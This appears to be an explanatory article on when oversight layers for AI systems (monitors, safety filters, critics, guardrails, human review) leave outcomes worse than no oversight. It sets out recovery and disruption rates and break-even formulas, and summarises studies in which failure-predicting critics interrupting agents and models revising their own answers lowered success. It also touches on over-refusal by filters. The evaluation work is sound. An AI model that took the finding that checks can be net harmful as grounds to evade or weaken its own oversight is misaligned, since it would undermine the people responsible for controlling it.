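# How to Tell When AI Oversight Leaves Outcomes Worse Than No Oversight

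## What it means for oversight to be worse than none

AI oversight is worse than none when the damage it does to work that would have gone well outweighs the damage it prevents. Oversight means putting checks on what an AI system does, so that a person or another program can step in before a mistake or misuse causes harm. An oversight intervention is any check that can stop, change, delay or reroute what an AI system or a person would otherwise have done. Engineers often call such a check a layer, and a chatbot or coding assistant may run behind several. A check that can stop a bad action can also stop a good one, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists wrong interventions alongside inaction among the risks that overseers face.

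The checks come in several kinds. A monitor watches behaviour and raises an alarm, like bank software that texts a customer about an odd card payment. A filter, or safety classifier, is a model or rule that labels requests or outputs as allowed or not, and blocks or reroutes those that are not, as an email spam filter does. A critic is a model that judges another model's work and gives feedback or triggers a correction, much as a grammar checker underlines a sentence and suggests a new one. A guardrail is a check around an agent (an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or placing orders) that can block or alter those actions. For example, a guardrail might return an error when a coding agent tries to delete a folder outside its project. Human reviewers can also block or alter actions, as when an office manager has to approve a purchase before the order goes out.

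Several terms describe how checks go wrong. A false positive is a harmless case that the layer treats as harmful. Over-refusal is a model's refusal of a request it should have answered. Some systems use a fallback, sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. This reduces the harm from a false positive but doesn't eliminate it. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for themselves. A mild example is a driver who stops looking over one shoulder because the blind-spot light is off.

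### Why a good detector can be a bad check

Developers tend to judge a monitor or a critic by how well it detects trouble. A standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC measures only ranking. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, illustrate this with prostate cancer. Dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told it is 4% and go without a biopsy.

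Even an accurate failure score is not enough to decide whether to intervene. It predicts what will happen if nobody steps in, but the decision depends on the difference between the outcomes with and without intervention. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Calibration Is Not Control*, using ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They replayed AI agents up to a chosen moment and then ran every available option from there: let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit. Among moments with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, and the two kinds of moment were so mixed along the score that no threshold could separate them. Better calibration (making events with a stated risk of 80% happen 80% of the time) cut the error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the resulting decisions,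 because rescaling a score does not reorder the cases. Training the same kind of predictor on how interventions turned out reduced the value lost, relative to the best available choice, from 0.51 to 0.09.

Robots give a starker example. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, took 15 pairings of a failure monitor with a set of simulated robot runs and judged each pairing by five common measures of detection and timing. The monitors passed 61 of these 75 checks. Then the researchers asked whether stopping and restarting the robot at each alarm would finish tasks more cheaply than never intervening, and none of the 15 pairings passed. On the two main sets of runs the robots failed only 11 to 14% of the time, so most runs were good ones that a false alarm could throw away. Even an ideal detector that spotted every failure at once could afford false alarms on no more than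 2.0 to 3.3% of the successful runs. One real monitor could afford about 1% and produced 7.25%. (All the failures were timeouts in a simulator, so stopping early saved time and nothing else. A robot that breaks things would change the prices. The timeouts also flattered the detectors: a "score" that only counted how long a run had lasted reached a perfect AUROC.)

An overseer's skill at explaining failures doesn't reliably predict whether its oversight will help, either. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best of 13 models at diagnosing failed runs afterwards but the weakest of five at intervening in runs as they happened.

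### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Every case has what statisticians call two potential outcomes, one with the oversight layer and one without. If the office manager turns down an order for a second printer, nobody will find out whether the printer would have been a waste of money or helped meet a deadline. For any single case, we can observe at most one of the two outcomes. Holland named this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a phrase that *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) repeats.

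The missing measurement is the no-intervention baseline, meaning the outcomes that the same system produces on the same cases without the oversight layer. Some software can run a task twice, once with the layer and once without it. Elsewhere, a team can use a hold-out, switching the layer off or ignoring its verdict on a randomly chosen share of cases. It can also run the layer in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them.

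Imagine that both outcomes are visible for every case, and that each is either a success or a failure. Four combinations are possible.

| | Fails with the layer | Succeeds with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without the layer** | Failure either way | Recovery |
| **Succeeds without the layer** | Disruption | Success either way |

A recovery is a case that fails without the layer and succeeds with it. A disruption is a case that succeeds without the layer and fails with it. Write p for the baseline failure rate, the share of all cases that fail without the layer. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that the layer turns into successes, and the disruption rate d is the share of baseline successes that it turns into failures. (These three rates are defined as in Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, a study of critics that interrupt AI agents.)

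Out of N cases, p·N fail without the layer, and recoveries add p·r·N successes. The remaining (1 − p)·N would have succeeded, and disruptions take away (1 − p)·d·N of them. Dividing by N gives the net effect, which is the average outcome with the layer minus the average outcome without it:

net effect = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The layer helps when p·r is larger than (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms in p gives p·(r + d) > d, so the break-even failure rate is

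p\* = d / (r + d)

If all errors are equally serious, the layer helps on average when the system fails more often than this rate and does harm when it fails less often. If r and d are equal, the system has to fail more than half the time for the layer to help.

Detection accuracy only partly determines r and d. If the layer leaves unflagged cases alone, r is the share of failures that it flags multiplied by the share of those that the response rescues. This is why *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) warns that an alert system's true positives are only an upper limit on the bad outcomes it can prevent. Similarly, d is the share of successes that the layer wrongly flags multiplied by the share of those that the response spoils.

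Take an invented critic that flags 90% of failures and 12.5% of successes, which is respectable detection. Say that its feedback rescues one in three of the failures it flags and spoils four in five of the successes it flags. Then r is 30%, d is 10%, and the break-even failure rate is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. Here is the same critic on two systems, each with 1,000 cases:

| | Weak system | Strong system |
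|---|---|---|
| Failures without the critic | 600 | 100 |
| Successes without the critic | 400 | 900 |
| Recoveries (30% of failures) | 180 | 30 |
| Disruptions (10% of successes) | 40 | 90 |
| Successes with the critic | 540 | 840 |
| Net effect | +14 points | −6 points |

The critic is the same in both columns, but the strong system has few failures for it to recover and many successes for it to disrupt. Zhang (2026) calls this a base-rate effect in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* A similar effect appears with the robots, where the largest saving that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found from any monitor came with a deliberately weakened robot that failed in 34% of runs. An oversight layer can therefore become harmful without anyone changing it, because the model underneath improved. In practice, r and d will change too. A stronger model's remaining failures may be harder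 to recover, or the model may be better at resisting bad feedback, so a team has to measure both rates again after an upgrade.

### When errors do not weigh the same

Counting a recovery and a disruption as equal is often wrong. Let H be the value of an average recovery and C the cost of an average disruption. Then

net effect = p·r·H − (1 − p)·d·C

and the break-even failure rate becomes d·C / (r·H + d·C). For the strong system above, 30 recoveries offset 90 disruptions once a recovery is worth more than three times what a disruption costs.

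When failures are rare and grave, oversight can cause many more disruptions per failure prevented and still be better than none. Suppose an agent would wipe a company's database in one task out of 10,000, and a guardrail stops 80% of those wipes but wrongly halts 2% of ordinary tasks. Over a million tasks, the guardrail prevents 80 wipes and causes about 20,000 disruptions, or 250 for each wipe prevented. If each disruption takes somebody ten minutes, 250 of them take about 42 hours of work, which most companies would accept to keep their database, even though an unweighted count makes the guardrail look terrible.

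If a layer's defenders can choose H after seeing the results, the same reasoning will justify almost any layer, so the weights need to be set in advance. H also has to be the value of the failures that the layer actually recovers. A guardrail that catches clumsy errors and misses catastrophic ones should get credit only for the clumsy ones. A trial of 1,000 tasks would probably contain no wipes, so the crucial recovery rate, the one for wipes, would still be a guess.

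Decision curve analysis, introduced in medicine in 2006, turns the weights into an "exchange rate" between missed cases and false alarms. Vickers and colleagues explain that a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. In their hypothetical example, 10% of men have a dangerous cancer, and a test finds 40% of those cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Per 1,000 men, that makes 40 cancers found and 90 unnecessary biopsies. With equal weights, the test is worse than biopsying nobody by the equivalent of 50 unnecessary biopsies. At nine to one, the 90 unnecessary biopsies count as 10 cancers, and the test is better than biopsying nobody by the equivalent of 30 cancers found.

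### Four verdicts that people confuse

An oversight layer is harmful on average, or "worse than no oversight" in the plain sense, when its net effect on outcomes is negative after weighting errors by their severity.

A layer is useless when it changes next to nothing. *What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?* (2019) describes an organisation that used a prediction system to pick out 6,747 customers as likely to have a "reclamation", the event it wanted to prevent, and emailed them. The predictions were reasonably accurate, but the reclamation rate was 4.0% without the system and 3.8% with it, a difference too small to tell from chance. A layer can also have a net effect near zero because its recoveries and disruptions cancel out. A small trial may miss a real difference, so finding no clear difference in one does not establish that the layer is useless.

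An oversight layer can improve outcomes and still use more resources than the improvement justifies. Suppose that human reviewers spend three minutes on each of 1,000 outputs and produce 20 extra successes. That is 50 hours of work, or two and a half hours per extra success, which is worthwhile for surgical plans but not for restaurant tips. For this reason, Zhang's formula for revised answers includes separate penalties for harm and computing, and Canale and Soulis deduct 5 points from a supervisor model's score on every run in which it intervenes, whether or not the intervention helps.

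The remaining verdict, that oversight harms some people but helps on average, is the one philosophers and statisticians argue about. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses the example of a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom still die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With either treatment, 80 patients in 100 survive. But treatment 1 saves 30 who would have died without treatment and kills nobody, while treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived without it.

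They define the harm of an action as how much better off a person would have been under some default action, or zero if the person would not have been better off. Benefit is how much worse off the person would have been under the default, or zero if the person would not have been worse off. They prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in average outcome between the action and the default. In the notation used here, with equal stakes, the benefit is p·r, the harm is (1 − p)·d, and the net effect is p·r − (1 − p)·d. The average alone doesn't show the harm, which matters when conditions change. If the disease killed only 10% of untreated patients, treatment 1 would still save 6 in 100, whereas treatment 2 would save 8 and kill 18.

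Oversight may also disrupt some people more than others. A filter against help with hacking will mostly get in the way of security professionals, who may gain little from it. Oversight can also cause harm indirectly. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) distinguishes direct from indirect harm in medical treatments, and the same distinction applies here. A monitor that never blocks anything may still do damage because people stop checking for themselves.

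The number of cases a layer has harmed is hard to establish. Kallus (2022) shows in *What's the Harm?* that even a perfect randomised experiment generally cannot reveal it, because the experiment never shows both outcomes for the same person. If half of the users shown the old version of a page click on it, and half of those shown the new version do too, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of all users start clicking and the other half stop. An experiment does set limits on the share harmed, which is at least the drop in the success rate, if there was one, and at most the success rate without the change or the failure rate with it, whichever is smaller. For the strong system above, an experimenter who saw only the totals could conclude that the critic spoiled between 60 and 160 cases in 1,000 (the true number is 90). For the weak system the limits are 0 and 400,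 which is hardly informative. More information about each case narrows the limits.

Some statisticians reject such counts. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the use of unobservable outcomes in treatment decisions "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, set out an alternative, interventionist definition, under which a treatment harms people who share the same known features if their expected outcome is worse with it than without it. An experiment can determine whether a treatment is harmful in this sense. Such counts also face a practical objection, because someone who gives a death caused more than four times the weight of a death prevented would refuse treatment 2 even if no other treatment existed, and 30 more patients in 100 would die.

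The critics have the stronger argument about whether to keep or remove an oversight layer, and that decision should depend on the weighted net effect. The disruption rate is still worth reporting separately because it shows what to repair and who is harmed by oversight that protects everyone else. Software that can run the same case with and without oversight answers much of the objection that nobody can observe this rate.

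### What "no oversight" can refer to

Richens and colleagues make the default action an input to their definition, something the person asking about harm has to supply. A doctor who withholds the standard treatment harms the patient, compared with giving it. A passing bystander who does nothing does not harm the patient, because the comparison there is with doing nothing. Claims about oversight have the same gap in them, and the choice of baseline can flip the verdict. Suppose that the strong system succeeds in 840 of 1,000 cases with its current layer, and (again with invented figures) consider four things that could stand in the layer's place:

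| Baseline | Successes per 1,000 | Net effect of the current layer |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | 900 | −6 points |
| The previous layer | 820 | +2 points |
| A sham layer that intervenes at random | 780 | +6 points |
| No release, so people do the work unaided | 700 | +14 points |

A team that ships an upgrade will naturally compare it with the previous layer, but an upgrade can be a real improvement on that layer and still leave users worse off than no layer would, as the one in the table does. Counting the people harmed, instead of averaging outcomes, makes this problem worse. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) constructs a tuberculosis example in which strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment does, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones do. Yet between two thirds and five sixths of patients would do better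 with no treatment than with the weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched at each step to the option that seemed to harm fewer people would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones, and end up with a worse option than no treatment. This kind of cycle cannot occur when average outcomes are compared on one fixed scale.

Comparing a monitor with a sham layer is a narrower test, which checks only whether the detector picks its moments better than chance. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared their robot monitors with random alarms at the same rate, and 5 of the 15 pairings passed, though none had passed when compared with never intervening. A decoy made by inverting one monitor's score also passed on all four sets of runs where they tried it. Beating random interruptions shows little when the interruptions themselves do the damage. Canale and Soulis use a gentler sham, restoring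 a run to an earlier point and letting the agent repeat its own original action. Subtracting the success rate of these replays removes the recoveries that a fresh attempt would have produced anyway.

Comparing an oversight layer with no release is fair only if the developer would have withheld the system without the layer, and would not have released it with a lighter one either. This comparison credits the layer with everything useful the system does, which is why the layer looks best in the last row of the table. It may be the right comparison when the risks are grave, but it also has to count the failures that release makes possible.

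## A critic that predicts failures and interrupts AI agents

In February 2026, Vasudev and colleagues at the AI company Writer published an experiment in which they trained a small critic to predict when an AI agent would fail and let it interrupt the agent. They compared the results with those of the same agent left alone. The critic distinguished failing runs from successful ones well, with an AUROC of 0.94 (1 is perfect). But with the critic on, one agent's success rate on a set of questions fell from 64% to about 38%.

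### The set-up

The critic was an adapted version of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model small enough to check an agent's steps without much delay. The researchers trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier agent runs, labelling each step by whether its run ended in success. They then tested its predictions on 1,372 steps from tasks it had never seen. (Those steps came from only 21 tasks, so the 0.94 is less certain than it looks.)

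The experiments tested the critic on agents built on three larger models, Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. The agents attempted 100 HotPotQA questions that require combining several facts, 30 GAIA assistant tasks that involve web browsing and other tools, and 202 simulated household chores from ALFWorld. Most conditions ran three times with different random seeds.

Whenever the critic estimated a chance of failure above 60%, it intervened in one of two ways. Under "rollback", the system undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. Under "append", the system kept the action but sent the agent a message saying that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure" and asking it to reconsider. Each agent could take up to 15 actions per task, and the critic could intervene up to three times.

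The researchers tried both methods with the critic's raw scores and with calibrated ones. Calibration can push many scores below the 60% line, so it changes how often the critic steps in. For GLM it cut interventions from 2.50 to 0.73 per task, and for MiniMax only from 2.78 to 2.71. That makes four versions of the critic to compare with no critic at all:

| Tasks | Agent | Success without critic | Success with critic (worst to best version) |
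|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, none of the 24 combinations of agent and critic beat the agent alone, and only one tied with it. The widely quoted drop of 26 points is roughly what MiniMax lost on HotPotQA with the least harmful versions, and MiniMax lost up to 34.5 points on GAIA.

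ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, was the exception. Qwen gained 2.8 points from appended warnings (p = 0.014), but this is weak evidence because the test was one-sided and the researchers had tried four versions. If 0.014 is uncorrected, like the p-values in their tables, correcting for the four versions raises it to 0.056. They also write that no intervention made things worse on ALFWorld, but three of the twelve combinations scored slightly below the baseline.

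By the paper's calculation, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. MiniMax's collapse far exceeds these thresholds. Of the other results, only Qwen's losses from appended warnings on HotPotQA are large enough to detect reliably.

### Was the critic interrupting at the wrong moments?

To check whether the critic was badly tuned, Vasudev and colleagues changed one part at a time, mostly with Qwen on HotPotQA, where the score to beat was 57%.

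Success rates ranged from 43% to 54% as the intervention threshold varied between 40% and 90%. A critic with 14 billion parameters, trained with the same settings, predicted failures slightly worse than the small one (an AUROC of 0.905), and the best of four attempts reached 0.927. The researchers attribute this to a lack of varied training data. But they never let the larger critic interrupt an agent, so we can infer little from this about what a highly capable critic would do.

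More detailed feedback had opposite effects on different agents. Replacing the stock warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the baseline, but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

In the most informative check, the researchers interrupted Qwen at random moments, as often as the critic would have, and it succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 51% with the real critic. Interrupting at half of all steps lowered success to 41.7%. The critic's choice of when to interrupt therefore added perhaps two percentage points, and the interruptions themselves lowered success by more than that.

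However, this control ran only on Qwen, not on MiniMax, the agent that collapsed. The critic also predicted MiniMax's failures least well (an AUROC of 0.897, against 0.982 for Qwen), so badly timed interruptions may explain more of the damage there.

Even perfect timing would not have helped much. The researchers calculated that if an oracle allowed rollbacks only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Letting the agent finish two attempts and always picking the better one would add 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, respectively. Selection has the advantage of not interrupting runs that are going well.

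Selecting between two attempts requires a way to recognise the better one. On questions where one attempt was right and the other wrong, the critic's scores identified the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. With so few cases, neither result can be distinguished from chance. Selection also takes twice the computing and works only if the unused attempt has no lasting effects, so it suits answering questions better than sending emails.

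### Why the first steps mattered most

Qwen could answer many HotPotQA questions immediately. When asked which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, it had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, at the first step. The critic interrupted, so Qwen started searching the web. The critic interrupted the search as well, and Qwen ran out of steps without submitting an answer.

If the critic predicts failure just after an agent has given a correct answer, and doesn't explain what is wrong, the agent can do little except change the answer or look for evidence it doesn't need. The extra steps give the critic more chances to interrupt. The share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

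Vasudev and colleagues traced every disruption they found to interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded almost immediately. They recommend making the critic wait until those steps are over. That's a sensible precaution, but two of their results make its value less clear. When they allowed interruptions only after step 5, Qwen still scored 53% on HotPotQA, four points below the baseline. This rule can't affect a run that has already finished correctly, so either later interruptions also did damage or four points is within the noise. On ALFWorld, waiting removed the benefit of rollbacks. Qwen's success rate was 4.3% with late rollbacks, compared with 5.8% with no critic and 6.9 to 7.9% with unrestricted rollbacks. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026) outlines a cleaner test that would vary when the critic intervenes within a single environment.

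### The 50-task pilot

The researchers recommend that a team test a critic on 50 to 100 tasks before deploying it, running every task with and without it. The team then estimates the failure rate p, the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d, and deploys the critic only if p exceeds the break-even rate by a safety margin. If d is larger than r, the researchers suggest choosing among finished attempts instead of interrupting agents.

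They demonstrated this with Qwen on 50 ALFWorld tasks. The agent failed about 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The break-even rate was therefore

p\* = 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82%

The critic should help, since 89% is above 82%. Rollback raised success by 4.7 points in the pilot, but on the full set of 202 tasks it added only 1.1 points with calibrated scores and 2.1 points with raw scores.

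Some of the counts behind these percentages are very small. If each of the 50 tasks was run three times, the published figures are consistent with 134 failures, of which the critic recovered 16, and 16 successes, of which it disrupted 9. With only 16 successes, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%. If the critic had no net effect, so that each of the 25 changed outcomes was equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur 23% of the time.

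In the pilot, p exceeds d/(r + d) exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions, which means the success rate went up. A team that cares about one agent on one kind of task can therefore compare the success rates with and without the critic. Separate estimates of r and d are useful for predicting the critic's effect at a different failure rate, such as after an agent upgrade, but random variation misleads most in those predictions.

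### Recoveries and disruptions with no critic at all

The same agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested each agent configuration ten times on 500 coding tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each configuration's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next word, did not remove the variation.

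In one of their examples, two runs were identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then the agent wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in one run and "check" the source code in the other. The first run failed and the second succeeded. A critic's warning changes the agent's text far more than that, so even a worthless warning can change the outcome by chance.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks. It always succeeds on 400, always fails on 300, and has a 50% chance of success on the other 300. In the first run it fails on 450 tasks, including 150 of the 50% tasks. If the agent reruns the tasks without a critic, 75 of those 150 will succeed, which looks like 75 recoveries, and 75 of the 50% tasks that succeeded the first time will fail, which looks like 75 disruptions. The right-hand column below adds a critic that causes failures on 40 of the 400 tasks the agent would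 always complete and never prevents a failure.

| | Plain rerun | Harmful critic |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the first run | 450 | 450 |
| Successes in the first run | 550 | 550 |
| Apparent recoveries | 75 | 75 |
| Apparent disruptions | 75 | 115 |
| Apparent r | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Apparent d | 13.6% | 20.9% |
| Net effect | 0 | −4 points |

The net effect is right on average in both columns because chance recoveries and chance disruptions cancel out, but r and d are both too high. The harmful critic's true r is zero and its true d is 40/550, or 7.3%.

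The same holds for any mixture of tasks. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability q, the chance that it fails first and succeeds second is (1 − q)·q, and the chance of the opposite is q·(1 − q). Call the average of this quantity over all tasks v. A plain rerun then gives

r = v/p and d = v/(1 − p)

so the net effect p·r − (1 − p)·d is v − v = 0. Putting these rates into the break-even formula gives p\* = p. Noise therefore drags the estimated break-even rate towards whatever failure rate the team happened to measure, and makes a critic look closer to breaking even than it is.

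This can lead a team to adopt a harmful critic. The one above cannot help at any failure rate, but its apparent rates imply that it breaks even when the agent fails 56% of the time. The team would therefore predict a gain of about 5 points from using it on a weaker agent that fails 70% of the time.

The inflation can be large with real agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents 64 times on each GAIA question and measured the variance between runs of the same question, which is an estimate of v. On the hardest questions, GPT-5 succeeded 44% of the time, and their figures imply that a plain rerun would show an r of about 17% and a d of about 21%. GPT-4o succeeded only 6.6% of the time, and a rerun would show a d of about two thirds. When an agent rarely succeeds, its successes are often luck, so the d of 56% in the ALFWorld pilot, where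 Qwen succeeded 11% of the time, may be largely noise.

The remedy is to run the baseline twice and count the recoveries and disruptions between the two runs. Any recoveries and disruptions beyond those counts when the critic is used are roughly the critic's effect. Vasudev and colleagues had several baseline runs but report no such comparison in the main text or the appendices.

Their figures for choosing between two attempts nevertheless allow an estimate. If both attempts ran without the critic, the gain from always picking the better one is the share of questions that one attempt got wrong and the other got right, which is v. The oracle's gain, similarly, is the share of questions that the critic recovered. Setting these beside the results for calibrated rollback on HotPotQA gives:

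| Per 100 questions | Qwen | GLM | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoveries with the critic | 7.7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Disruptions with the critic | 10.0 | 6.3 | about 30 |
| Changes in each direction from a plain rerun | 11.0 | 6.7 | 11.0 |

For Qwen and GLM, the critic produces no more recoveries or disruptions than a plain rerun would. A smaller analysis in the appendices puts the rerun figure at 5 to 6 for both, which would leave room for a modest real effect. For MiniMax, the critic produces about 30 disruptions, far more than chance would, and 4 recoveries, fewer than a plain rerun would.

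Noise can make a component look harmful when it has no effect. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), which describes a system that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, tested removing parts that run after the ranking and cannot affect it. Removing one of them still appeared to improve accuracy by 2.4 points across 624 patients, because each test ran the ranking model again.

Noise varies from system to system, so a team can't rely on a figure measured on another system. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their replayed ALFWorld decisions five times, the best option changed at only 4.2% of the moments they checked. For the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues studied, detecting a true difference of 2 points would typically take about nine full runs of each version, and detecting a difference of 1 point would take 36.

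### Do better interventions escape the problem?

Vasudev and colleagues tested deliberately simple interventions, and later work suggests that more informative ones can do better. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained critics of similar size (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) to check a coding agent's actions before they take effect and suggest specific corrections. The critics learned from judgements about whether intervening would help finish the task. On 50 coding tasks, the larger critic raised one agent's successes from 15 to 22, with eight recoveries and one disruption. A rival critic that commented every five steps produced one recovery and six disruptions with the same agent.

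So a small critic can help, at least when the agent fails 70% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 60% to 66% on these tasks, but that is a gain of only three tasks. Changing how the critic reused earlier computations should have made no difference, yet the first agent then completed four fewer tasks.

Whether an intervention helps also depends on the kind of failure. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) analysed about 720,000 agent runs and examined the effect of feeding errors back to the agent and letting it retry. On one set of reading questions, this fixed 76.9% of failures that had produced a visible error, such as an answer in the wrong format, but only 1.3% of those that had not. On spreadsheet tasks the gap was much smaller, at 21.5% against 17.4%. Unlike an error message, a bare prediction of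 failure doesn't give the agent anything specific to fix.

Jin and colleagues also found a collapse similar to MiniMax's. Written instructions optimised for one model cut the score of a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, from 62.0% to 13.6% on a version of HotPotQA. Most of its responses still contained the correct answer, but the instructions had led it to fill the answer field with a worksheet. Good results with one agent therefore don't remove the need to run the test on the next.

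Other results are mixed. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), plain-language interventions solved some coding tasks and broke others. They did not consistently improve success, though they sometimes reduced computation. In *AgentTether* (2026), a more elaborate system's interventions helped with 13 banking tasks and hurt 3, but made almost no net difference on retail and airline tasks. The developers tested the system only on tasks the agent had initially failed, so they could not measure how often it would cause failures in runs that would otherwise succeed.

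Agents also fix many of their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors and found that agents recovered unaided from 54.8% of those in desktop tasks and 32.8% of those in web tasks, typically within two or three steps. This supports giving an agent a little time to recover, unless the error does immediate harm. But Duan and colleagues did not test any interventions, so they could not show that waiting leads to better results.

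A more direct approach is to train the critic on how interventions turn out, which worked in Zhang and colleagues' replays. They also tried it on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, where the intervention was to hand the task to a stronger model. A controller that reacted to predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks and succeeded on 37%. One trained on the results of past handovers handed over 35% and succeeded on 45%. Handing over every task succeeded on 40%, so this intervention also worked better when the second controller chose when to use it.

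In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) propose deciding at random whether to intervene at each point where the system could step in, to find out which interruptions are worth keeping. Comparing final outcomes with and without the intervention gives an estimate of its average effect at that kind of moment. This avoids matching individual runs, which can make chance changes look like recoveries. In a simulated shop, they estimate that reviewing an agent's proposed actions improved success for several kinds of order handling. In another test environment, the effect of such review varied with the agent and the task.

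## Reviewers that change correct answers and correct code

The critic made MiniMax run out of steps. A reviewer that waits until the work is finished can't do that, but if it can change answers, it can replace a right one with a wrong one. The simplest case is a model that checks its own answer.

### Rechecking without new evidence

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review their answer for problems and answer again, without giving them any new information. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

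In some earlier papers that reported large gains from similar procedures, the researchers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The model was never asked to revise a right answer, so the procedure could fix wrong answers but couldn't spoil right ones. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the multiple-choice questions, but guessing would have done nearly as well. Each question has five options, so two different random guesses from the remaining four would fix about half of the 24.2% it missed, raising its score to 87.9%.

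Another gain came from a weak first prompt. A model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the prompt didn't make clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues added that instruction, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt, and review lowered this to 75.1%. A fair no-intervention baseline therefore needs instructions as good as the reviewer's, and as much computing. When copies of a model debated their answers to maths problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses, but a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

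### Twenty-nine models revise their own answers

These models are now old. In September 2026, Zhang, whose base-rate effect was described earlier, published a much larger test of 29 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). The models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Zhang then showed each model its own answer and told it to check that answer.

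Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The largest drop was on BoolQ, where Devstral-2-123B went from 91.4% to 30.5%. That is worse than random guessing, so many of its revised answers were probably in a format the scoring program couldn't read, and Zhang counts those as wrong. Unreadable answers would also harm an automated system, but they are weak evidence about the model's judgement.

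Two of the Llama models show why the failure rate matters so much:

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before revision | 82.6% | 10.7% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Disruption rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Break-even failure rate | 35% | 13% |
| Net effect | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the smaller model changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger model's rate. Revision still helped the smaller model a great deal and slightly hurt the larger one, which had few wrong answers to correct.

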